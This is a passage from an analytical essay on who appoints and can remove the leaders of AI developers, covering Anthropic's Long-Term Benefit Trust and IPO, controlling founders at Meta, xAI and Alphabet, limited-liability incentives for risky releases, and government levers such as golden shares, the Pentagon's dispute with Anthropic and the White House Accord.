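Nonbinding advice can still affect a decision. If the managers disagreed among themselves, they might have accepted the trustees' view, particularly since the trustees could later replace most of the board. But the advice changed nothing if Amodei already wanted a limited release. To judge whether the advice had any effect, outsiders would need to know what the managers planned before they consulted the trustees. It would also help to know of a case in which the trustees advised more caution than the managers wanted.

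When loops described the structure in early October 2026, the trust agreement and a voting agreement that the Trust appears to have joined were still secret. The trust agreement would show exactly how shareholders can override the trustees and whether there are further rules for choosing trustees. The voting agreement may limit whom the Trust can appoint, or it may contain nothing important. The Trust also doesn't have to file public reports about itself. loops thought Anthropic might publish both agreements as part of its listing, but argued that a company whose stated purpose is to benefit humanity should already have done so.

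The prospectus, which Anthropic made public in late October, describes the Trust's main powers but does not specify who makes the final decision about a dangerous release. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen any explicit requirement for managers to leave such decisions to the board. If there is no such requirement, the Trust could choose excellent directors who learn of a release only after it happens.

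### What the listing changed

Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, the most ever raised in an initial public offering, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Weinberg and Pau had reported in August that the company was preparing shares with extra votes for its founders, whose stakes had shrunk as it raised money. Amodei owned about 2%. The company settled on the single Class F share that the founders control together.

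Before the listing, holders of common shares elected two directors, Amodei and his sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president. Investors with preferred shares, which gave them extra rights, elected a third, Yasmin Razavi. With their new share, the founders now decide all the elections that the Trust doesn't. The Trust kept its four seats, but the founders are more powerful than when they held a small minority of the votes.

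The founders' control could also protect the Trust. Without it, a hedge fund that wanted faster releases might buy shares, win the three ordinary seats, and campaign to abolish the Trust. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that the public has to trust the founders' good intentions because it can't outvote them. But the public would also have to trust the hedge fund, which would have a much clearer reason to want faster releases.

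Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" because one holder elects most of the board, so Anthropic can skip some of the exchange's rules on independent directors. Daniela Amodei sits on the committee that nominates directors, according to KSL. The Trust still elects its four directors, but an executive who helps suggest candidates may influence which ones it considers.

The listing also made Anthropic richer, which may give its leaders more freedom to delay releasing a model. On 30 September it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, and had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing power. Only $69.8 billion of that falls due within a year. Anthropic's share of the money from the listing, about $79 billion according to Hindustan Times, would alone cover the year's payments. The company can therefore probably afford to hold back a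 model for two months. A two-year delay would be harder to afford, because Anthropic needs fast-growing revenue to pay the rest of its commitments. Even trustees with no financial stake would have to choose directors for a company that must make these payments.

### Could the Trust replace Amodei?

To remove Amodei, the Trust would need its directors to vote him out. With all four seats filled, they could outvote the other three. The founders' 50.1% wouldn't help Amodei at that stage, because it doesn't count in elections for the Trust's seats.

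If the founders and employees can overrule the Trust together, they could help Amodei after a dismissal by threatening to take away the Trust's powers unless it brought him back. If four of the other six founders had lost confidence in him, they could refuse to help, and the dismissal would probably stand. If most of them remained loyal, the trustees would be in much the same position as OpenAI's directors in November 2023.

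In a fight over Amodei, Anthropic's employees would have somewhat less to fear than OpenAI's did, because they don't have to wait for a private share sale. Anthropic's shares trade every day, and employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day of trading. The fight might lower the share price, but it wouldn't stop them from selling. They could still resign together, and a rival could still offer to hire them all.

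The Trust could have some effect without winning such a fight. Amodei might avoid a reckless release because he isn't sure the other founders would protect him. But the trustees would have to learn about the release in time, and he would have to believe that they might act. Their slowness to fill an empty board seat gives him less reason to believe it.

The Trust's power should grow when the founders leave. If fewer than three of them remain in the group for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which the founders' and employees' special shares disappear. The Trust would still elect most of the directors, and nobody else would have a guaranteed majority of the other votes. KSL reports that the board would also become staggered, which normally means shareholders can replace only some of their directors each year. A chief executive hired at that point would owe the job to directors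 the trustees had chosen, and couldn't rely on fellow founders for protection. Those trustees may not have joined yet, and the current trustees will help choose them.

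## Investors and controlling founders as appointers

Anthropic's trustees are unusual, because at most companies the people who choose the directors own shares and gain when the price rises. But owners don't all want the same amount of risk. *Dispersed shareholders* each own a tiny part of a company, and many of them own a little of every large company through a pension or an index fund. A *concentrated investor*, such as a venture capital fund, has put enough money into one company to influence it. A *controlling founder* holds enough votes that nobody can dismiss them.

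### How limited liability changes a gamble

Shareholders have *limited liability*, which means they can lose what they paid for their shares but don't have to pay the company's debts. If an AI developer owes the victims of an accident more than it is worth, it goes bankrupt and the victims bear the rest of the loss.

Suppose a developer worth $100 billion is choosing between two release plans. The careful plan is certain to add $4 billion to its value. The fast plan has a 98% chance of adding $7 billion and a 2% chance of causing an accident that does $400 billion of damage, which a court would order the developer to pay for. If the owners had to cover the whole bill, the fast plan would be worth, in billions of dollars:

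0.98 × 7 − 0.02 × 400 = −1.1

With limited liability, they can lose only the $100 billion company:

0.98 × 7 − 0.02 × 100 = 4.9

The owners therefore prefer the fast plan, although it does more harm than good. The legal scholar Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that people who can't pay for all the harm they might cause tend to take too little care.

Owners have less to lose when their company is worth less. In this example, they prefer the fast plan whenever the company is worth less than about $143 billion. Investors in a struggling developer therefore have the most reason to want a leader who takes big risks. Investors in a developer worth $1 trillion would choose the careful plan here, but they might still choose a risky one if the possible damage ran to many trillions.

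### Owners of the whole market

An index fund that owns the same fraction of every listed company also loses money when an accident damages other businesses. If a developer's model shut down banks and factories, the fund's shares in those companies would lose value. Any compensation the developer paid them would only move money from one of the fund's investments to another.

The table shows what the fast plan is worth to each owner. In the row where half the damage falls on listed companies, they also receive half the compensation. The careful plan is worth $4 billion in every case.

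| Owners | Expected value of the fast plan | Plan they prefer |
|---|---|---|
| Own only the developer, with unlimited liability | −$1.1 billion | Careful |
| Own only the developer, with limited liability | $4.9 billion | Fast |
| Own the whole market, and all the damage falls on listed companies | −$1.1 billion | Careful |
| Own the whole market, and half the damage falls on listed companies | $1.9 billion | Careful |
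| Own the whole market, and none of the damage falls on listed companies | $4.9 billion | Fast |

Owning the whole market can therefore make up for limited liability, but only for harm that lowers share prices. An accident that killed hospital patients without disrupting business would barely affect the fund.

Such a fund also gains less when one developer beats another. If the fast plan's extra revenue came from customers of a rival the fund also owned, the fund would gain nothing from the faster release.

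These shareholders have good reason to want a cautious leader but little power to get one. BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, holds about 2.8% of the votes at Meta and 2.5% at Alphabet, Google's parent company. It invests mostly for clients, and if it paid experts to study a developer's safety tests, every other shareholder would benefit without paying. When a company's shares are spread among many holders, its leader may respond more to the share price than to any one shareholder.

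### Venture investors and founders

Concentrated investors have more reason to watch the company closely, and they can often influence who runs it, sometimes without a board seat, as Microsoft did at OpenAI in 2023. But a venture capital fund expects many of its investments to fail and relies on a few enormous successes. Limited liability already caps the fund's losses, and its managers bear little of those losses while typically keeping about a fifth of the profits, so they will usually want a bold leader. An investor with most of its wealth in one developer would be more careful.

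A founder's preferences are harder to derive. Suppose the founder of the $100 billion developer owns 14% of it. Shareholders expect to gain about $860 million more from the fast plan than from the careful one, so the founder's share is about $120 million. But the fast plan also brings a 2% chance that the founder becomes known for a disaster. A founder who would give up more than $6 billion to avoid that disgrace should choose the careful plan. A founder who badly wants to be first might choose the fast plan even if it lost money.

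A founder whose share of the votes far exceeds their share of the stock can delay work for safety, or spend to win a race for prestige, while other shareholders bear most of the cost. If the founder owns 14% of the company and a safety delay costs it $10 billion, the founder loses $1.4 billion and the other shareholders lose $8.6 billion. The split is the same if the company spends $10 billion on winning a race for prestige. Jensen and Meckling made a similar point about founders who buy grander offices after selling some of their shares, but their argument applies equally to founders who accept losses for the sake of safety.

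### Who controls Meta, xAI and Google DeepMind

All three developers belong to companies that give insiders' shares ten votes each. Fortune (2026) notes that companies tend to say such shares let founders focus on the long term, while critics say they make founders less accountable.

| Company | Who controls it | Share of votes | Share of ownership | Can other shareholders remove the controlling founders? |
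|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | 60.8% | About 13.5% | No |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Elon Musk | About 82% | About 42% | No |
| Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | 52.7% together | Less than 11% | Not while the two vote together |

Zuckerberg and Musk are also the chief executives of their companies, so each is both appointer and leader. Page and Brin sit on Alphabet's board but let Sundar Pichai run the company, though they could have replaced him.

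### Meta under Mark Zuckerberg

The voting figures for Meta come from its *Proxy Statement* (2026), which it sends to shareholders before its annual meeting. Eleven of the twelve director nominees counted as independent, meaning roughly that they don't work for Meta or have close business ties to it. But Zuckerberg has enough votes to elect or reject every nominee, so a director who wanted to dismiss him would be challenging the person who decides whether they keep their seat.

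In 2026, an investor proposed that Meta move to one vote per share, claiming that 88% of outside shareholders had supported the idea the year before. The proposal could not pass without Zuckerberg's support, because he had almost twice as many votes at the May meeting as everyone else combined, according to the attendance figures in Meta (2026). Shareholders rejected all the outside proposals, according to Barchart's *Meta Platforms investors reject proposals as Zuckerberg bets big on AI* (2026). With one vote per share, Zuckerberg would still be the largest shareholder, but he would need other shareholders' support to win a vote.

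The board can't do much through his pay either. He takes a salary of $1 a year, with no bonus and no new shares.

Meta's directors defend the arrangement by saying it lets the company focus on the long term. Zuckerberg has used that freedom. In 2025, Meta spent about $21 billion, or 18% of its costs, on Reality Labs, which makes virtual-reality headsets and smart glasses. A founder who can spend that much on a distant goal could also accept a long safety delay, if he thought it was worthwhile.

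A founder whom investors can't remove may also insist on speed when they would rather slow down. The investor who proposed equal votes complained that Meta lost $214 billion of its market value in October 2025, when shareholders were alarmed by its spending on AI. They were worried about their money rather than about safety, but a leader they could dismiss might have cut back.

### xAI under Elon Musk

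Musk's AI company, xAI, bought his social network X in March 2025, and another of his companies, SpaceX, bought xAI in February 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes both deals as being between companies under common control. Musk was therefore on both sides of each deal, and moving xAI into a much larger company didn't give anyone independent of him the power to choose its leaders.

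SpaceX said in a filing shortly before it sold shares to the public in June 2026 that Musk would have about 82% of the votes after the sale. His Class B shares also let him elect a majority of the board on his own. Fortune (2026) puts his ownership at 42% and reports that pension officials objected to carrying most of the financial risk without a say in how he runs the company.

The Council of Institutional Investors, a group of large investors, raised further objections in a letter, *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026). Only Class B shareholders can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director, and their special rights have no expiry date, though the council wanted a limit of seven years. It also objected to bylaws that let shareholders sue on the company's behalf only if they hold at least 3% of it, and that send many other disputes to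 private arbitration. These bylaws weaken the courts as a check on a leader whom shareholders without Class B stock already can't dismiss.

Musk told Tesla's investors that he wanted a larger stake in the company, but not so much control that the board couldn't fire him if he went "crazy", according to *Elon Musk’s Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX After Its Public* (2026). He has that much control at SpaceX.

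Joining SpaceX may have changed how much risk xAI's owners want to take. After a disaster at xAI, they could now lose government contracts for rockets and satellites as well as the AI business. In the release example, owners with more to lose were more careful. But courts normally treat a subsidiary as a separate company, so SpaceX might be able to let xAI go bankrupt and keep most of its other assets.

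SpaceX also rents computing power to Anthropic, one of xAI's rivals, for $1.25 billion a month, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). That is $15 billion a year, equal to about 80% of SpaceX's 2025 revenue. Like an investor who owns several developers, Musk therefore has less to gain from driving Anthropic out of business. He also has a reason to oppose an industry-wide slowdown, because it would reduce his customers' need for computing power.

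### DeepMind's attempt to become independent

DeepMind's founders tried to limit Google's power over the London laboratory before they sold it. In the year before the 2014 sale, the two companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. 9to5Google reports that the agreement gave an ethics board sole control of any artificial general intelligence DeepMind built, "whenever it may be created". All three founders were rumoured to be on the board.

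The founders later negotiated for a more independent legal structure, at one point suggesting something like a nonprofit. Google, which was covering DeepMind's large losses, ended the talks in 2021 after several years, according to *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, told staff that an ethics board made up mainly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work (Fudzilla (2021)). Such a board may give good advice, but most of its members depend for their jobs on the company they are supposed to restrain.

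Google had reason to promise DeepMind independence before the sale, because it needed the founders to agree. It had less reason to extend that independence afterwards. DeepMind's researchers could still have threatened to leave, but they would have had to find another source of money and computers. It is unclear whether any of the 2014 agreement still applies. The commentary *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* argues that Google has since broken a condition of the sale by letting the US Department of War use its models, including for autonomous weapons.

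In August 2026, Hassabis gave up the title of DeepMind chief executive, and nobody replaced him. Google said he was moving to a larger role focused on science and long-term strategy. Three DeepMind engineers interviewed for Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026) thought power was shifting from London to Google's California headquarters and that the laboratory was losing some independence.

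DeepMind's leaders therefore answer to Pichai, Pichai answers to Alphabet's board, and the board depends on Page and Brin. Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) lists Page with 27.4% of the votes and Brin with 25.3%, so they have a majority only together. A shareholder proposal, PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, lists their share of the ownership. If the two disagreed about a dangerous model, other shareholders could decide which of them won. Neither Zuckerberg nor Musk depends on a partner's votes in this way.

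Alphabet's pay scheme also affects how much risk Pichai has reason to take. Many of the shares that he and other senior executives receive depend on how Alphabet's returns compare with those of 100 large American companies. They get no shares if Alphabet ranks very low and twice the target number if it ranks very high, as it did for the three years to 2025. Because the number can't fall below zero, the scheme resembles limited liability. A catastrophe that hurt all 100 companies equally wouldn't change Alphabet's ranking, although the shares would be worth less. Alphabet's compensation committee says that paying executives largely in shares they receive over several years discourages short-term risks. That is probably true of ordinary business risks, but a rare disaster might not happen until long after the executives had been paid.

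### One person's judgement or a board's

When one person controls a company, its policies depend on that person's views, whereas a board tends to outvote its most extreme members. In *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance* (2005), Adams, Almeida and Ferreira found that share returns varied more at companies whose chief executives had more power over decisions, with some of these companies doing very well and others very badly.

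Suppose, as in the earlier example with five developers, that one person in five would take reckless risks with AI. If a single person controls each developer, the chance that at least one developer is reckless is 67%. If each has a board of seven independent people who decide by majority vote, the chance falls to 16%. This difference matters a great deal if, as in Polborn's model, the least careful developer sets the risk for everybody.

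Boards are safer in this example because most people are careful. If three in five people were reckless, a seven-person board would make the reckless choice 71% of the time, compared with 60% for one person. Someone who thinks the whole industry is heading for disaster might therefore prefer individual control, since an unusual founder could choose differently from the others. The calculation also assumes that directors decide independently, which is doubtful when a founder can remove any of them.

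### Are founders too optimistic?

People who start AI companies may also underestimate the risks, because those who see the most danger are less likely to start one. Suppose the true risk of a disaster is 10%. A third of potential founders think it is 5%, a third think it is 10%, and a third think it is 15%. Their average estimate is correct, but if only those who think the risk is below 8% go ahead, every actual founder will believe the risk is half its true size.

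Founders in general seem to be optimistic. *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success* (Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg, 1988) surveyed almost 3,000 people who had recently become business owners. About 81% thought they had at least a seven in ten chance of success, and a third thought they were certain to succeed. They were less confident about other businesses like their own. The founders who control giant companies are also those whose bold bets succeeded, so they may learn to trust their instincts too much.

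This evidence is about commercial optimism, and a founder can be overconfident about sales while worrying about safety. Musk warned about the dangers of AI for years before he started xAI, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because of such worries. They may instead be optimistic about how much safer AI will be in their hands than in other people's. An ordinary board can at least look for a chief executive without these biases. Nobody chose Zuckerberg to run an AI developer, because he already controlled Meta when it became one.

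### The case for a founder nobody can dismiss

A founder who can't be dismissed may be the only leader able to stop training when stopping is very expensive. If a hired chief executive paused training for a year, the share price would probably fall, and investors could elect directors who promised to resume. Zuckerberg could ignore investors who objected. He could also pay for a long pause without asking them for money, because Meta made $83 billion in operating profit in 2025.

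This job security matters more than the leader's own caution for long pauses, but less for short ones. Suppose a hired leader would want to pause after half of all alarming test results, and a more optimistic founder after only 30%. If directors would let the hired leader go through with 40% of year-long pauses, the hired leader would pause for a year after 20% of the results, compared with 30% for the founder. If directors would accept 95% of two-month delays, the hired leader would delay after about 48% of the results, and the founder still after 30%.

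Some research on hired managers supports the idea that secure leaders are more cautious. *Playing It Safe?* (Gormley and Matsa, 2016) found that managers of American companies took less risk after new state laws protected the companies from hostile takeovers, even when this cost shareholders money. But those managers were probably protecting comfortable jobs, so their behavior is a poor guide to that of a founder who wants to build the world's most powerful AI.

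Self-preservation could also lead a controlling founder to stop a dangerous project. Musk and Zuckerberg presumably don't want to die in a catastrophe, and either could halt a project quickly, while the managers of a large company might each wait for somebody else to object. But the founder would have to recognise the danger in time, which an optimist is less likely to do. A founder who is certain that a rival will build the same model may also see no point in stopping.

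A controlling founder who pauses development can restart it the next day, because no board or shareholder can enforce the pause. Rivals would therefore have less reason to slow down than if the founder had accepted a binding limit. To make the pause convincing, the founder would have to let someone else block a restart, giving up some of the control that made the pause possible.

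## Governments as appointers

A government could make a founder's pause binding by writing it into law. Governments also sometimes choose or force out the leaders of organisations that do dangerous work. The table lists the ways they do this, starting with the most complete control.

| Form of influence | Power over the choice of leader | Power over a release | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ownership | Appoints and dismisses the leader | Makes the decision | The Manhattan Project |
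| Right to name some directors | Has some of the board's votes | Has some of the board's votes | Comsat |
| Special share | Depends on the terms, and may include a director | Can block whatever the terms list | ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary |
| Approval of appointments | Can reject a candidate | None | BAE Systems' American subsidiary |
| Informal pressure | Persuades or threatens the appointer | Persuades or threatens the leader | Nvidia |

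### Oppenheimer and the bomb

The US government ran the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and could put anyone in charge. The army gave the job to General Leslie Groves in September 1942. Within weeks he picked the physicist Robert Oppenheimer to run the laboratory that would design the bomb. Oppenheimer had never managed anything large, and army security officers distrusted him because of his communist friends and relatives. In July 1943 Groves ordered them to clear him anyway, calling him "absolutely essential to the project".

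Groves wanted somebody who could build a bomb quickly, but Oppenheimer still took at least one extreme risk seriously. When Edward Teller suggested in 1942 that a nuclear explosion might set the atmosphere on fire, Oppenheimer told his superiors, and physicists worked on the problem until they were satisfied that it wouldn't happen. The original reason for the hurry was the fear that Germany would get the bomb first, but Groves and Oppenheimer didn't slow down when Germany surrendered in May 1945.

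In 1949 Oppenheimer chaired a committee of scientists that advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. President Truman went ahead, and in 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission took away Oppenheimer's security clearance after a hearing in which his opposition to the bomb was among the charges. The head of a government AI laboratory who knows this history might hesitate to recommend a pause.

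Elected politicians had little control over the Manhattan Project. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew it existed, and that Franklin Roosevelt's vice president, Harry Truman, learned of it after Roosevelt died.

### Directors, shares and dividends

Under the Communications Satellite Act of 1962, the US government shared control of Comsat, a new private company that would run satellite communications. Telephone and telegraph companies bought half of its shares, and the public bought the rest. Each group elected six directors, and the president named three more with the Senate's consent.

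Three directors out of 15 can't dismiss a chief executive on their own, but they can decide the vote if the other 12 split evenly. Directors named by the president would also learn whatever an AI developer's board learned. Directors normally have a duty to keep the company's secrets, so they might not be free to pass this information on unless a law defined when they could warn the government.

Owning shares doesn't necessarily give a government even this much influence. In 2025, the US government took nearly 10% of the chipmaker Intel without any board seats (Thubron, 2026, *US government could take a stake in OpenAI*). SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI* reports that OpenAI has discussed giving the government 5% of the company, and that Altman wants other AI developers to do the same. The shares would go into a public fund modelled on the one that pays Alaskans a dividend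 from oil. Congress would probably have to approve the fund. Trump has since said "I might" when asked about taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic (CoinGape, *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

Critics warned of a conflict of interest, because the government would be both shareholder and regulator. But the government already gains when AI developers do well, because it takes $21 of every $100 of company profit in federal tax. A 5% stake would entitle it to only about $4 of the remaining $79. The dividend could matter more, because voters who received a cheque every year might punish a politician who slowed AI development.

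### Special shares and party committees in China

The Chinese government can influence private technology companies through tiny shareholdings that carry special rights. In 2021, a firm owned by state bodies, including a fund linked to the internet regulator, bought 1% of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns the video app Douyin. The firm then named one of the subsidiary's three directors. The subsidiary holds licences for ByteDance's services in China. State-backed investors have taken similar stakes in subsidiaries of Alibaba and in the social network Weibo. These stakes let officials see how the companies operate and give them a say over what users see. We can infer little from them about how the same officials would treat a dangerous AI model.

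The Chinese Communist Party also has committees inside many private companies. Chinese law requires companies to let party members organise, and senior managers often sit on the committees. A vice-president has led the one at ByteDance, for example. The party chooses the top executives of the largest state-owned companies. Its committee at a private company usually has no legal right to choose executives, but a chief executive would be unwise to ignore it.

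Chinese officials can remove a leader without using either arrangement. Jack Ma, who founded Alibaba and controlled its financial affiliate Ant Group, criticised regulators in a speech in October 2020. Within days they halted Ant's stock market listing, which would have been the largest to date. Ma largely disappeared from public life for months and gave up control of Ant in 2023.

The United States has also begun to use special shares. When Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in 2025, the American government received a "golden share" that lets it veto plant closures and some other decisions. A similar share in an AI developer could let a government block the release of a dangerous model, much as the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee can. The government could also use it to block a safety measure it disliked, such as moving a model's development abroad to avoid military use, so the share's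 effect on safety would depend heavily on which decisions it covered.

### A right to say no to a candidate

The Pentagon can insist on approving some directors of American defence contractors that have foreign owners. BAE Systems, a British company, runs its American subsidiary under an agreement that gives the Pentagon this power. The Pentagon uses the power to protect military secrets, but an AI regulator could use a similar one to reject a chief executive with a record of hiding accidents.

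This is easier for officials than finding a good leader themselves, but it leaves them with whomever the company proposes next, who may be only slightly better. It also does nothing about leaders already in the job, such as Zuckerberg and Musk, unless the law makes them apply for approval too.

### Trump and Nvidia's chief executive

In November 2026, Trump helped Jensen Huang get his job back as chief executive of Nvidia, although Trump had no formal power there. Most leading AI developers use Nvidia's chips to train their models. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Huang had resigned after admitting an affair with a businesswoman whom American officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. Beijing denies that she was a spy. On 17 November, Nvidia's chairman said that the directors did not intend to bring Huang back. Five days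 later they voted unanimously to reinstate him, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Reportedly Joined NVIDIA Board Call*.

"I convinced them," Trump said of the directors. He had argued that Nvidia and the country were better off with Huang, and several cabinet members also lobbied the board, according to Business Standard's *Why Trump pushed to bring Jensen Huang back on top* (2026). Nvidia acknowledged that senior officials had given the board "input" and said this made it confident that Huang posed no national security risk. *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* (Mollman, 2026) notes that federal authorities were still investigating the suspected spy.

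The directors may have wanted Huang back anyway, since Nvidia lost roughly $1 trillion of market value in the days after he left and its shares rose by more than 30% on the news of his return. But a board that depends on the government for export licences would find it hard to refuse a president. A statute and a court protected Lisa Cook when Trump tried to dismiss her from the Federal Reserve, but no such law protects a company's directors from a president's pressure.

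Trump's reasons had little to do with safety. Business Standard reports that he worried about the stock market and about a Chinese company hiring Huang. He also had between $12.5 million and $58 million invested in Nvidia at the end of 2025, though the White House says outside managers run his portfolio and he can't influence it.

### Would a government choose more careful leaders?

The public bears most of the risk from a dangerous model, so it seems fair for elected officials to choose the people who decide whether to take that risk. A government also has more reason than investors to consider harm to people outside the company, though how much more depends on whose harm it counts and what other goals it has.

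In the earlier example of an early release worth $15 billion, shareholders gained if the chance of an accident, p, was below 1%, but the world gained only if it was below 0.2%. Suppose the company is American, so that an accident costs Americans its whole value of $1.5 trillion, plus 26% (about their share of the world economy) of the $6 trillion of damage to everyone else. A government that counts only its own citizens' gains and losses would favour the release if:

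p × $3.06 trillion < $15 billion

So p must be below about 0.5%. The government is more careful than the shareholders but less careful than the world would like. If officials believe that releasing early is worth another $15 billion in military advantage over China, the limit rises to about 1%, and the government is no more careful than the shareholders.

Elections can make politicians more careful about AI if voters care about it. Lau and colleagues report that more than half of the voters in a November 2026 NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. But voters choose a president for many reasons, the president chooses an official, and the official would choose the developer's leader. Each may want something different from whoever chose before them. A politician facing an election may also prefer growth now to safety later, just as presidents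 have pressed central bankers for lower interest rates. Voters also can't punish anyone for a near miss that is kept secret from them.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In a dispute over military uses of Claude, the American government pushed for fewer restrictions. Anthropic supplied the model to the Pentagon but barred its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. In early 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the Pentagon be able to use it for any lawful purpose. Amodei refused, arguing that today's models weren't reliable enough to control autonomous weapons.

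On 27 February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he would label the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally used for suppliers through which a foreign adversary might do harm. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related order.

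The Pentagon had a serious argument, because nobody elected Amodei and a company that can refuse lawful military uses has some control over how the country defends itself. But the rules on autonomous weapons come mainly from the Pentagon's own policy, which it can change without asking Congress. Allowing "any lawful purpose" therefore lets the Pentagon set many of the limits itself.

The dispute was about what Claude could do for the military, rather than how long Anthropic should test it. But it suggests that if the Pentagon had been able to choose Anthropic's chief executive, it would probably not have chosen one who refused its terms.

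Trump has also opposed slowing AI development in general. In September 2026, when Altman and Amodei supported pacing it so that safety work could keep up, he rejected the idea, saying he would "never stifle the growth" of the technology and that "whoever wins AI wins", according to CoinGape. Judging by their public statements, an elected president was less cautious than two chief executives he might have replaced if he had the power. A president with different views might well choose more careful leaders.

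The administration may have been more cautious with particular models than its speeches suggest. Artvoice's *OpenAI Has Proposed Giving The US Government A 5% Stake* reports that Washington held up the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and made Anthropic temporarily limit access to its most advanced models. The article gives few details, so it is unclear how long the delays lasted or who ordered them. A government that opposes a general slowdown can still have good reasons to delay a single model, especially one that could help its enemies.

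### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports. It leaves the choice of leaders to the companies but asks for four layers of checks on them:

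- technical controls that monitor what models can do and stop them from hacking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator that checks them independently
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the teams and the auditor, and makes sure that somebody fixes the problems

According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, there is no government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, and an auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. Financial auditors face the same temptation, but they must follow detailed rules and can lose their licences.

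The board committee is the part of the accord most relevant to who appoints whom. The clause quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) calls for an independent committee but mentions no power to halt a release or dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's safety committee already has more power than the accord calls for. Directors are also less independent at a company such as Meta, where Zuckerberg alone can decide whether they stay.

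The signatories met members of Trump's AI task force on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will only "aim" to have the board committee meet by the January date. If a company has no such committee yet, its managers may choose the auditor before the directors who are supposed to oversee the audit have met. The company could fix this by letting the committee confirm or replace the auditor at its first meeting.

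The accord says that it may make sense to turn these steps into law as the technology develops. Until then, a company that missed a deadline would risk embarrassment and the president's displeasure. Directors may take the risk of displeasing the president seriously after the Nvidia affair, but that risk depends on what the president wants at the time.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump created the task force, which he calls the Super Intelligence Force, and chose Jay Clayton to lead it. Clayton is the director of national intelligence and used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission. According to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*, the other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of technology; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office and was a managing partner at the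 venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Michael had led the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic.

The force has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and what the federal government should do about them. It will also examine how companies report hacks and other incidents, and how the government could use its existing powers to respond better, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). The announcement does not give the force power to appoint or approve a developer's leader, or to stop a release. The force could recommend that Congress create such powers, or persuade agencies to use their own more aggressively.

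Clayton has said that "the risk of not being first is high", according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026). The force answers to Trump and his chief of staff, and Trump can dismiss any of its four leaders, so it is likely to follow his priorities, whatever its members privately think about the danger.

In November, the Justice Department announced a task force to coordinate investigations and prosecutions involving AI. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) says the task force will also write guidance on evaluating companies' compliance measures. If prosecutors treated a company more leniently for having a strong safety committee, directors would have a reason to create one. But the department also wants to promote innovation "without burdensome regulation".

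Congress may be stricter after Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. Lau and colleagues report that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for giving the government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. That authority would apply regardless of who ran the developer, but someone would still have to choose the official who used it.

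### A careful public developer

A government could set up its own developer and tell it to put safety first, instead of choosing the leaders of private companies. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that such a developer can improve outcomes in the race model, where firms divide their resources between speed and safety. The government developer may reach AGI safely before the others do. UChicago Harris adds that it could also encourage private developers to be more careful.

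The result holds only "in some environments", as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues put it. One difficulty is that a public developer adds another competitor, which makes the race riskier in their model. A simple example, separate from theirs, shows what the result depends on. Suppose two private developers are equally likely to reach AGI first, and whichever wins has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. A public developer then joins the race, with a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins.

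| Public developer's chance of winning | Private developers' risk after it joins | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| It does not join | 10% | 10% |
| One in three | 8%, because they become more careful | 6% |
| One in three | 10%, because they don't react | 7.3% |
| One in three | 14%, because they hurry to stay ahead | 10% |
| 3% | 10%, because they don't react | 9.8% |

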